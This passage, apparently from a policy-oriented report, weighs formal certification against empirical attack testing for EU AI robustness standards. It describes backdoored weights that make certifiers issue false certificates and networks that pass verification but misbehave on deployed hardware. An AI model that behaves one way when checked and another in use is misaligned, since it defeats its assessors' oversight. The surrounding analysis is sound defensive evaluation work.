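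*RRISE* proposes to save time by training a second network to predict the votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also tries to reduce the sampling, and notes that certified accuracy falls sharply if the original network was not trained on noisy images.

### How large the certified changes are

A third approach builds the guarantee into the network by constructing every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network then can't increase that distance either, which gives a reliable upper limit on L, the steepest slope of the margin. CLEVER, by contrast, estimates L, and its estimate can be far too low. Dividing the margin by the upper limit gives a certified radius with almost no extra computation.

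Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion parameters, far beyond anything in the verification competition. Their best results were:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Correct on unaltered images | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

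The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained models. The CIFAR-10 model nearly matches the ordinary accuracy of the best networks on RobustBench. A guarantee therefore no longer requires giving up as much accuracy as it did for the network certified at 8/255, although these radii are much smaller than they look.

Cullen and colleagues calculate the ℓ∞ change that an ℓ2 certificate fully covers by dividing the certificate's radius by the square root of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55. A radius of 0.14 therefore covers a change of about 0.0025 in every colour value at once, or about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack that changes every value by one step is outside the guarantee, though it may still fail. The smoothing example's radius of 1.16 covers about five steps.

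Rotating a photograph slightly can change many colour values by a large amount, so neither measure helps much with rotations. Cullen and colleagues also stress that a certificate guarantees an unchanged answer, not a correct one. If an attacker alters an image before the system receives it, the system may certify the wrong answer. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set by counting only correct answers, but a product in use has no correct labels to check against.

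Some critics argue that certificates may create a false sense of security, and that attackers who can see the radius can use it to guide their search. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but expect users to read "guaranteed" as a broader promise than the mathematics supports. This is an objection to how people present certificates, and a standard could address it by requiring every claim to include the measure, the radius and the share of images covered.

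### Rounding errors and deployment

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can make a certificate false. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search of the certified test images found none.

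Murray then assumed that an attacker controls the network's weights. The attacker adds a huge constant to the signals in one layer and subtracts its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but on a computer they leave large rounding errors. The altered digit classifier still reached 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found an image within the radius that changed the answer. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the certificates were false. Both figures are lower limits, since the search could have missed some false certificates.

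Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers. Such a network can pass verification and still misbehave on the customer's hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

Murray's results suggest that rounding is a minor concern for an honest manufacturer with an ordinary network. It matters more when the assessor can't trust whoever supplied the weights. Murray also offers a certifier that adds an allowance for rounding. It takes milliseconds per image and lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. The certifier assumes a standard form of computer arithmetic, so an assessor would have to confirm that the product uses it.

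### Whether the proved property is the one that matters

The argument for demanding proof is strongest where failure would be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish failure rates of one in a billion in any practical amount of time, and an attacker will look for inputs that the tests missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) therefore proposes that high-stakes AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

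Sceptics reply that nobody can yet write the first two parts for most real situations. ACAS Xu is an exception. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state in numbers when the system should advise a turn. No formula defines which of all possible images contain a pedestrian, and a manufacturer that had one would have little need for a neural network to find pedestrians. Engineers therefore prove narrower properties, such as stability around particular photographs, and have to argue separately that these make the car safe.

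One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how wide the gap can be. It concerns text classifiers that could help a chatbot recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The set's developers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted every version into 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The winner proved that the classifier was right throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a real failure. A rewording that nobody thought of may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

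Another set of problems covers a realistic kind of change, in which an indoor robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with a proof.

Supporters of proof can answer that tests also rest on assumptions about the world, and that a written specification at least opens those assumptions to criticism. This is a real advantage when the specification is short and its terms have a clear physical meaning, as with ACAS Xu, but a much weaker one when the world model is itself a neural network. In a third set of problems, for example, one network generates pictures of a car ahead, another estimates the car's distance, and the verifier checks the two together. A proof covers the generated pictures. Whether it also holds for a real road depends on how faithful those pictures are, which engineers can only find out by testing.

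## Arguments for and against an empirical standard

Even a proof about generated pictures depends on tests of those pictures, so a robustness standard can hardly avoid testing. The dispute is over whether tests alone should be enough for a product to meet the standard.

### Large networks and natural conditions

The standard should accept tests because it has to apply to the products that companies sell, and many of these contain networks far too large for today's verifiers. A test can run on a network of any size. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, also want the evidence to come from tests, along with statistics and structured arguments. Their reason is that nobody can yet explain the inner workings of many AI systems well enough for the explanation to serve as an engineering proof of safety.

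But the best available evidence can still be too weak, and a regulator can then refuse approval or require protection outside the network. In its report on Article 15, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, so a provider may be able to comply with an imperfect network if other measures control the risk. For example, a car could check its sign reader's answers against a map of speed limits. The JRC adds that this will not always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging techniques may be unable to comply at all. The size of modern networks is therefore a good reason to test them, but it does not justify approving them on the test result alone.

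Tests can also cover conditions that proofs do not. A proof needs a mathematical description of the permitted changes. Nobody has one for real fog or a new group of patients, but a tester can still collect examples. *Lost in Vagueness* describes a network for detecting signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on both Chinese and American images. The test directly measures the effect of the difference between the two populations, which no perturbation budget describes.

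The result covers only the hospitals in the sample, and a simulated condition can be a poor substitute for the real one, as simulated fog was. Better data can fix both problems, so the argument is a good one for testing under natural conditions. It doesn't support attack testing, because attackers don't choose inputs at random from a representative sample.

### Comparable results and minimum levels

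Buyers and inspectors need to compare products. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without a shared standard, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and every assessor would have to work through evidence that is hard to compare. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that research results are also often not comparable, so it isn't always clear what works under which conditions.

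Common rules solve this only if they specify what testers measure, which the ISO/IEC draft does not. But a single test for every product would produce comparisons that mean little. *Lost in Vagueness* compares the tuberculosis network with one that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples. Both networks classify medical images, and both studies used the same performance score. However, the kidney study tested six attacks at three strengths each, because tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the tuberculosis study tested a change of population.

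Bisconti and Galisai propose a compromise in which a general standard defines families of tests and separate standards for each sector set the metrics and thresholds. Results could then be compared within a sector, such as between two triage tools, but not across sectors. That is enough for most buyers, who choose between products for the same job. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between computers, and that providers supply a software environment in which others can repeat the test. This would help with discrepancies like the one AttackBench found between two versions of the same attack.

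Carlini and colleagues' case for small budgets supports a more modest argument. An attack can prove failure, so a standard with a low threshold could remove the worst products, even if it showed little about the rest.

A modest minimum works for fog and sensor noise. A rule that a sign reader must get at least 60% of signs right in fog would exclude very poor products and few others. No comparably modest threshold exists for attacks at the usual perturbation budget. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 0% under AutoAttack, so even a 10% requirement would exclude nearly every network whose developer had not trained it on attacked images. That training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and sometimes in fog as well. If nobody has a reason to attack a product, the requirement could remove the better system and keep the worse one. Someone has to decide which threats a product faces before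 a minimum makes sense.

### Crash tests and cryptography

Other industries certify products by testing them. A car has to pass crash tests, although nobody has proved that it protects passengers in every collision. If tests are good enough for cars, they might be good enough for neural networks. Bisconti and Galisai make a milder version of this argument, noting that the tasks they would set for AI providers, such as analysing hazards and linking each one to a control and a test, are not new in engineering.

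Car crash tests are a reasonable model for testing a classifier's robustness to fog, if the test images are representative, but not its robustness to attacks. In a crash test, the tester fixes the speed, angle and barrier. Real collisions do not adapt to the car's design, whereas an attacker can adapt to the classifier. A slightly faster impact also usually does only slightly more damage, so engineers can learn something about similar collisions from one test. A classifier, however, can change its answer after a change to the image that is too small to see.

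Cryptography is a closer match because its standards have to withstand attackers. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a particular mathematical problem, but they usually cannot prove that the problem is hard. They believe it is hard largely because years of public attempts to solve it have failed. A robustness standard could arguably be based on the same kind of evidence.

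Cryptographers have much stronger evidence than a typical robustness test provides, though, because they all attack the same published design. In May 2026, the US agency NIST announced the third round of its contest for new digital signatures and thanked the cryptographic community at large for helping to analyse the schemes (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). A manufacturer's sign reader, by contrast, is one of countless different networks, and perhaps only one laboratory will ever examine it.

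Cryptographers also leave a wide margin by choosing keys so large that the best known attack would take impossibly long. Neural networks have no such margin. The network with the best confirmed score on RobustBench already misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, so any improvement in the attack causes further errors.

Adversarial training comes closest to a publicly reviewed scheme. Its reported results have largely held up through years of attacks, and a standard could reasonably give weight to that record. But the record is evidence about the training method, and a particular network trained this way can still have faults, such as gradient masking.

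### HAWK and the value of surviving review

Even this stronger kind of evidence can fail suddenly, as it did for HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme (a way to check that a message is authentic) designed to resist future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes its developers as an international team that included researchers from Leiden and from Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute. HAWK had come through two years of expert review and was still a candidate in NIST's third round.

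On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that the attack took 60 hours of work by the model and cost about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day.

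HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the shortest distance between two points of a lattice is very hard when it has many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, used a symmetry of HAWK's lattice to prove that anyone who can solve this problem in n/2 + 1 dimensions can recover the secret key of HAWK-n. For HAWK-256, a version whose key Anthropic reported recovering, that means 129 dimensions. HAWK's designers agreed that the attack roughly halves the size of the attacker's problem. The work grows roughly exponentially with that size, so a task of 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would shrink to about 2⁶⁴.

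Two years of review had established only that the reviewers had not found an attack with the methods they used, even though the symmetry was present throughout. The length of the review was also a poor measure of its strength, since 60 hours with a new tool uncovered an attack that the review had missed. A record of failed attacks, including one for a neural network, loses some of its value whenever attackers get better tools.

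A second weakness involved the assumptions behind an earlier analysis. HAWK's specification claimed some additional security properties and cited a 2024 paper in support. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the claim for HAWK exactly as specified. Several of the properties have to hold even when attackers register a public key they chose themselves, but HAWK's reference software barely checked whether such keys were valid. A robustness test carries a similar risk if its threat model omits something a real attacker can do.

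In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) called the discovery good news because the evaluation process had worked. This view has some merit, since HAWK's designers had published the scheme in full and outsiders could find the flaw before anyone deployed the scheme. But the process did not guarantee that someone would find the attack before HAWK became a standard. One withdrawn candidate also does not show how often reviewed schemes fail, since other candidates are still in the contest.

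Robustness testing usually lacks the openness that made this outcome possible. If a manufacturer keeps its network secret and a laboratory tests it in private, outsiders are less likely to find a weakness before the product goes on sale.

### What a failed attack is worth

The teams led by Athalye, Tramèr and Nasr have repeatedly shown that a weak attack can fail even against a fragile network. Passing a network because an attack failed therefore risks approving a fragile one.

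A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack usually succeeds against fragile networks. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 networks, half of them fragile. If its attack breaks 90% of the fragile networks, the other ten pass with the 100 robust ones, so 9% of the approved networks are fragile. If the attack breaks only 20% of them, 80 fragile networks pass and the share rises to 44%.

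For the kinds of network that RobustBench accepts, AutoAttack probably resembles the stronger of these attacks, because other attacks have rarely lowered the networks' accuracy much further. Developers' own tests of new kinds of defence have often been no better than the weaker attack. A laboratory that doesn't know how often its attack misses a fragile network cannot calculate how likely a network that passes is to be robust.

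This objection defeats any empirical standard that treats a pass as a guarantee against attackers. A standard can still treat a pass as evidence if the attack has a good record on similar networks. The objection is also weak against tests with random noise or representative fog, unless the required failure rate is too low to confirm with a practical amount of testing.

### Training to the test

Developers work to improve whatever the standard measures. A test measures only part of what people mean by robustness, so scores can rise while the unmeasured parts stay the same or get worse. Bisconti and Galisai, who favour standards, concede that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching over the ability to handle new data. Li and colleagues made a similar complaint about ImageNet-C.

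A standard should encourage training for the test if the test conditions match the conditions of use. A manufacturer that improves its sign reader in realistic fog has made a better product. Attack tests are different because a developer can raise the score by weakening the attack instead of improving the network. Dummy classes weaken AutoAttack, for example, and a developer may not realise it.

The objection is therefore decisive against an attack test that is fixed and published in advance, but much weaker if the tester keeps some of the data secret and adapts the attack after the developer has finished. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require regular updates to the collection of simulated threats and adversarial testing by teams organisationally independent of the developers.

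Adapting the attack to each network makes results harder to compare. Two laboratories that design their own attacks may reach different figures for the same network, possibly because one has more skilled staff. A fixed attack is better for rankings because every network must be tested under the same conditions, but approval tests aim to find out whether a product fails, so an adapted attack suits them better.

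### Whether the methods are ready

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that a test written into a standard may be out of date for much of its life, because attacks can change within months while standards take years to write and revise. It notes that benchmarks can also become obsolete within months.

Recent dates support this argument. The search by Nasr and colleagues broke MetaSecAlign about three months after MetaSecAlign was published. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standard on quality management for AI took about as long just to get from adoption by CEN-CENELEC, on 12 July 2026, to legal effect as a harmonised standard, on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC has promised that its AI committee will start on the next version of its accelerated standards immediately after publication, which should help, but it describes the accelerated procedure as exceptional and temporary.

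In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues, writing for ENISA, classed adversarial examples, and the measurement and certification of robustness against them, as active research. They thought some areas were not yet mature enough for full standards. First documents, such as the 2021 ISO/IEC technical report, were possible but would probably need regular updates. They warned that this immaturity could leave gaps in the standards for Article 15, and recommended funding research into countermeasures and more systematic benchmarking.

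The JRC was somewhat more optimistic that year. In May, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that European standards were already planned to fill many of the gaps. In September, however, the JRC's cybersecurity report acknowledged that methods for securing AI models had limitations.

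By October 2024, the JRC had lowered its expectations of what a general standard could specify. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* accepted that it may not be possible to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It asked for requirements on how providers choose robustness measures and on their test conditions. It also reported that drafting was slower than participants had expected. *Lost in Vagueness* objects that it is hardly feasible for standards to be both general and precise enough for specific uses, as the JRC wants.

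ENISA's doubts now look too strong for ordinary image classifiers, given AutoAttack's record, but they still hold for language models, as most of the twelve defences re-evaluated in 2025 failed. The methods have advanced faster than the standards. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft of May 2026 devotes only about four pages to verification and testing, and work on the separate robustness standard began three months later.

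How much testing is enough is also unsettled. In February 2026, researchers from the JRC and the Commission's AI Office published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations of the most advanced general-purpose models can be informative without being too burdensome. JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) says deciding how much testing to require, and how demanding to make it, "is not straightforward".

The ageing of attacks rules out a standard that names one attack and keeps it for years, but it is a weaker objection to one that requires the strongest suitable attacks known on the day of the test. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a regularly updated repository of recommended methods, to which providers could contribute. Those contributions would only be informative, so a manufacturer could go on using an outdated attack if the standard itself still listed it as sufficient.

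### Who chooses the test

A standard that lets the manufacturer choose both the attack and the threshold lets it largely determine its own result. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the AI Act's deliberately open-ended rules make the provider responsible for judging the risk level and taking appropriate measures. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that too much room for interpretation could lead to superficial compliance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

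Defenders of flexible standards reply that no single threshold can suit every product. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an error rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. But the manufacturer doesn't have to set the threshold, since a committee for medical devices or a public authority could do it. The objection that manufacturers could choose their own thresholds therefore applies only to a badly written standard. It also applies to formal methods if the manufacturer can choose the size of the certified change.

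Independent assessors help only if they know how to attack a network. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that no standard adequately described the competence organisations need to test and certify AI systems. They warned that unqualified assessors could make bad assessments and bias the market. In a 2024 brief, the JRC asked for criteria for assessors' competence, including for providers that assess themselves.

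The EU is building some expertise of its own. European Commission (2026) announced a European evaluation capacity that should start work in 2027 and cover cybersecurity. ENISA and the JRC will create a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity. The evaluation capacity is meant to support the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, so the bodies that assess sign readers or medical software will still need skilled staff.

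### False assurance

Buyers and authorities may take compliance with a standard as a sign that a product is safe, and the presumption of conformity gives that belief legal weight. If the test is weak, fragile products can gain the same status as robust ones, and people may take fewer precautions than they would with no standard. *The risk of unreliable standards* (Casarosa, 2024) raised the problem of reliability for cybersecurity under the AI Act.

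The European system has some protection against this. According to the JRC's 2024 brief, a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission says each harmonised standard will also have an annex linking its clauses to the legal requirements. Bisconti and Galisai note that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine this annex. They add that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but does not remove the provider's duty to comply with the law.

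An annex can show that every legal requirement has a matching clause, but not whether the test in that clause would detect gradient masking. The consultants would need experience with attacks to judge that, and Article 15 sets no minimum score for them to check against.

Any weak standard can give false assurance, including one based on proofs about tiny input changes. The danger is greater with attack tests, because they give an upper estimate of robustness that readers can easily mistake for an ordinary measurement. A standard could require manufacturers to state which attacks the product withstood, at what budget and on what date. That would help an expert buyer, but a passenger in a car that uses the product would probably never see it.

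## What an adequate standard would contain

A passenger who never sees the test report depends on whoever approved the product. An adequate standard would therefore limit what a manufacturer may claim and set rules for the test. The existing drafts contain several of the necessary rules but are weakest on attacks.

### A claim tied to a use

A manufacturer should have to state which aspect of performance will hold up, under which changes, and in what use. The right metric depends on the use. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, a video filter for children should block some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, while a shoplifting detector may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. A rule that both must keep their overall accuracy could be met even if the filter let more harmful videos through or the detector missed more thieves.

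The claim also determines what counts as a refutation. If a developer claims resistance to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues count only attacks within that limit as refutations. Other attacks may be useful research, but they don't contradict the claim. A manufacturer could exploit this by claiming very little, so someone else has to check that the limits suit the product's use.

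The ISO/IEC draft already requires organisations to document the intended domain, but it does not require an outsider to check the domain or the limits. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft has a clause on operational context.

### Separate claims for natural change and for attack

A single score would let a good result under noise hide a bad one under attack. One network in the *PRBench* tests kept 99.1% of its correct answers under random noise and none under AutoAttack. The average of the two, about 50%, would mislead buyers whether they expect noise or attackers.

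An adequate standard would also require separate results for different kinds of attack. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 networks against input changes measured in several ways.

A manufacturer that claims general robustness should face a wider set of tests. Carlini and colleagues suggest random rotations and shifts, common corruptions, and Gaussian noise of increasing strength, and they warn developers not to train on these tests. A manufacturer that claims robustness only to fog can reasonably train on fog, but when the claim is general, the tests stand in for conditions that nobody thought to list.

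The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 already describes separate requirements for corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. The ISO/IEC draft requires a separate test for each perturbation where possible, but leaves the organisation to decide whether those perturbations include attacks.

### A threat model

The standard should require a written threat model for the claim about attacks, so that a product cannot pass only because the tester lacked information that real attackers will eventually obtain.

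Manufacturers will want to keep some things secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the developer can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can calculate the numbers by comparing actual and expected outputs. A standard could use these conditions to define what a manufacturer may withhold from the laboratory.

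The threat model also has to match the way attackers can interfere with the product. Someone who tampers with a road sign can add a sticker but cannot change individual pixels in the car's camera image. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers identifying threats and what the attacker is assumed to know, while the ISO/IEC draft mentions only a maximum perturbation.

### Rating the effort an attack takes

Attackers also differ in their resources. Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products, accounts for this with *attack potential*, a score for the effort an attack requires. Its evaluators follow a shared manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO and IEC also publish as a standard.

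The score is the sum of points for five factors:

- **Elapsed time:** how long the attack takes.
- **Expertise:** how skilled the attacker must be.
- **Knowledge of the product:** how much inside information the attacker needs.
- **Window of opportunity:** how much access to the product the attacker needs.
- **Equipment:** what tools the attacker needs.

As an example with invented point values, suppose an attack scores 3 for a month of work, 6 for expert skill, 0 for using only public information, 1 for easy access and 4 for special equipment, for a total of 14. If 14 falls in the "moderate" range, a product certified only against "basic" attackers does not have to withstand this attack. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that evaluators do not have to test for it either.

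General tables do not suit every technology. Smartcard evaluators use their own tables and point values, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), and they rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

ISO and IEC are now preparing a similar table for deep learning, which is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. The project, ISO/IEC 25959, mainly covers image recognition. It began in September 2025, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. ISO recorded the end of a comment stage on the working draft on 25 February 2026.

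BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the proposal published by the British standards body, gives the reasons for the project. Evaluators must search public sources for possible weaknesses, but about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory cannot try thousands of attacks in an evaluation that should take a few months, so the table would let it exclude those that need more effort than the certificate covers.

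The proposal keeps the five factors but would express them in terms that researchers already use, such as white-box or black-box access, computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the number of queries and how noticeable the change is. It would also include guidance on fitting Common Criteria's four levels (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High) to the three in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Basic, Substantial and High). Three examples show how the choice of attacks would depend on the risk:

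| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to concentrate on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use | Black-box attacks that need little knowledge of deep learning |
| Significant | A checkout that recognises groceries | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a patch that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one |
| High | Object recognition in a self-driving car | White-box attacks on the same or similar defences, adapted to real lighting and camera angles |

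A certificate of this kind would support a claim about effort, which a robust accuracy figure alone does not. Carlini and colleagues would assume a fully informed attacker at every level, so the certificate would allow weaker tests than they recommend. A low-level certificate can still be accurate if it states that the laboratory tried only simple attacks.

The boundaries between levels need care. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of an attack can almost always run 1,000. A table that gave extra points for such a small difference in computing time would make some attacks look harder than they are.

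### When AI lowers the cost of an attack

Attack potential assumes that skill is scarce, but AI is making it less scarce. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that unskilled people may already be able to exploit many systems that lack security updates. They used to need code from a better programmer, but an AI agent can now write and run it for them. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* how Claude Mythos Preview, which later broke HAWK, found thousands of vulnerabilities autonomously.

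This evidence concerns ordinary software, and exploiting a known software flaw is a different task from fooling a classifier. But the *Claudini* and *AutoAdvExBench* experiments showed that an agent can also write an attack on a neural network from a published paper, though with mixed success on real research code.

Of the five factors, expertise and elapsed time are likely to fall fastest, because an agent can supply the skill and work without breaks. Access is likely to fall more slowly for some attacks, because someone still has to walk up to a road sign to put a sticker on it. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) lists automation and the need for physical presence among the influences on an attack's cost. A rating for a sticker attack should therefore last longer than one for an attack that anyone can send over the internet.

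An outdated rating can do harm. If evaluators rated an attack "high" in 2025 but a novice can carry it out in 2027, a product certified at the basic level may never have been tested against it. Other rating systems have the same weakness. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), from a French AI association, judges the ease of an attack by time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, which are nearly the same five factors.

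The ratings would still help a laboratory decide which attacks to try first, because their order can stay roughly right even as the attacks get easier. To keep the levels valid, a standard could define a novice as someone with the best publicly available AI tools, date each rating, and require a new rating at every retest. It should also follow smartcard evaluators in scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, because once somebody publishes working code, finding the attack takes no effort and only the effort of repeating it still protects the product.

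### Data rules

Test data must represent the intended use and be independent of the training data. Without independence, a sign reader could score well because it was trained on photographs of the same signs taken a second earlier. The ISO/IEC draft requires representative data and a written justification of how the organisation obtained them. But it only recommends taking care over independence "as far as is reasonably practical", which is too weak for a certificate.

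An adequate standard would also require separate results for each important group, because the overall score depends on the mix of cases. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used mostly by men. If it recognises 85% of men's sentences and 95% of women's, it scores 90% on a balanced test but 87% when four in five speakers are men. With the separate results, a buyer could recalculate the score for a different mix.

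The draft has no rule that keeps the test data from the manufacturer. A manufacturer that has the test images can adjust its network until it passes, so the laboratory should collect at least some of the images itself and keep them secret.

### Attack rules

A manufacturer could satisfy the ISO/IEC draft using only FGSM, a one-step attack. Carlini and colleagues state that its inventors never meant it as a strong test and that nobody should use it alone. Their 2019 checklist is a much better starting point for a standard.

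The laboratory needs the complete product, including any filters, and has to know how it works. It should then design attacks for that product and use several different kinds:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the network's slopes.
- **Score-based attacks** use only its scores.
- **Label-only attacks** use only its final answer. They are slow, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident.
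- **Transfer attacks** use images that fooled a similar network.

The attacks must differ substantially from one another. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and an older method that differs from it mainly in its starting point, so running both adds little.

A failed attack may only mean that the tester made a mistake. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that such mistakes are common in white-box tests and calls for extra checks. The checklist contains several:

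| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Keep raising the budget | The success rate climbs to 100% | The attack does not work properly |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | They succeed less often than the attack | The attack misses easy failures |
| Compare attacks with and without gradients | Those with gradients do better on almost every image | The network masks its gradients |
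| Attack a similar network without the defence | The attack succeeds | The attack would fail on anything |

The first check is that the attack has converged, meaning that more computation no longer improves it. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacking one defence required a million. Attacks without access to the network's workings can need more than 100,000 queries.

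Convergence does not prove that an attack is strong. In the earlier toy example, PGD with too large a step would have failed no matter how long it ran. Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend varying the step size and starting from at least ten random points.

A budget of half the full colour range is enough for the second check. It lets an attacker turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no network can do better than guess what the picture showed. If a ten-class network still appears to classify 40% of images correctly at that budget, the attack has failed.

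An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack, as in AutoAttack. Suppose two attacks each break 300 of 1,000 images, and 200 images are broken by both. Then 70% of the images survive each attack, but only 60% survive both.

Later work has added to the checklist. AutoAttack supplies a minimum set of attacks, though Talluri's review cites a newer attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defences. Talluri also proposes at least 50 repeated runs for products that behave randomly, because of what happened with a group of defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before the network classifies it. These defences looked robust when researchers ran the cleaning step only once and calculated its gradients incorrectly, but the robustness collapsed when others corrected both errors.

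The testers should also be independent of the developer. The checklist doesn't require this, but its reasoning supports independent testing. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily convince themselves that it works, and they ask developers to publish their code and trained networks so that others can check. A company that won't publish its product can at least give an outside laboratory full access.

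The paper also warns against following its checklist blindly, calling it "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not. A standard should therefore use the list to reject poor test reports, not to approve products. It could also require the laboratory to explain in writing why its strongest attack suits the product, and require a second expert to review the explanation.

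Other documents cover parts of what an adequate standard would contain. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report with no binding requirements, sorts attacks by the knowledge they need and discusses when a tester may stop. One of its stopping criteria relies on an estimate of the network's steepest slope, made in the same way as CLEVER's, so a rounding step could make a tester stop too soon. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models* also covers when a test of a computer-vision system is complete.

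### Statistical reporting

A standard should require every score to be reported with the number of images tested and a confidence interval, so that readers can judge its precision. For a score of 62%, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 75% with 50 images, and from about 61% to 63% with 5,000.

The ISO/IEC draft mentions confidence intervals only in an example where the tester repeatedly resamples the training data and trains a new network each time. The spread of the results shows how much the training method depends on its data. But a customer buys one trained network, and so needs a confidence interval for that network's score on new images.

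The report should also give the accuracy on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and do little damage, any loss of this accuracy may be unacceptable. If the product can refuse to answer, the report should show how many unaltered images it refuses, because a system that rejects every input can't misclassify any of them.

### Acceptance criteria fixed beforehand

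The ISO/IEC draft already requires a threshold set beforehand, but a sector committee or a public authority should choose it instead of the manufacturer. The standard must also specify which number has to reach the threshold, or the manufacturer can pick the calculation after seeing the data. Suppose the threshold for fog is 83% and a sign reader gets 850 of 1,000 foggy signs right. Its score of 85% passes, but the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is 82.8%, which fails. A one-sided 95% lower bound, which allows for error in only one direction, is 83.1%, which passes.

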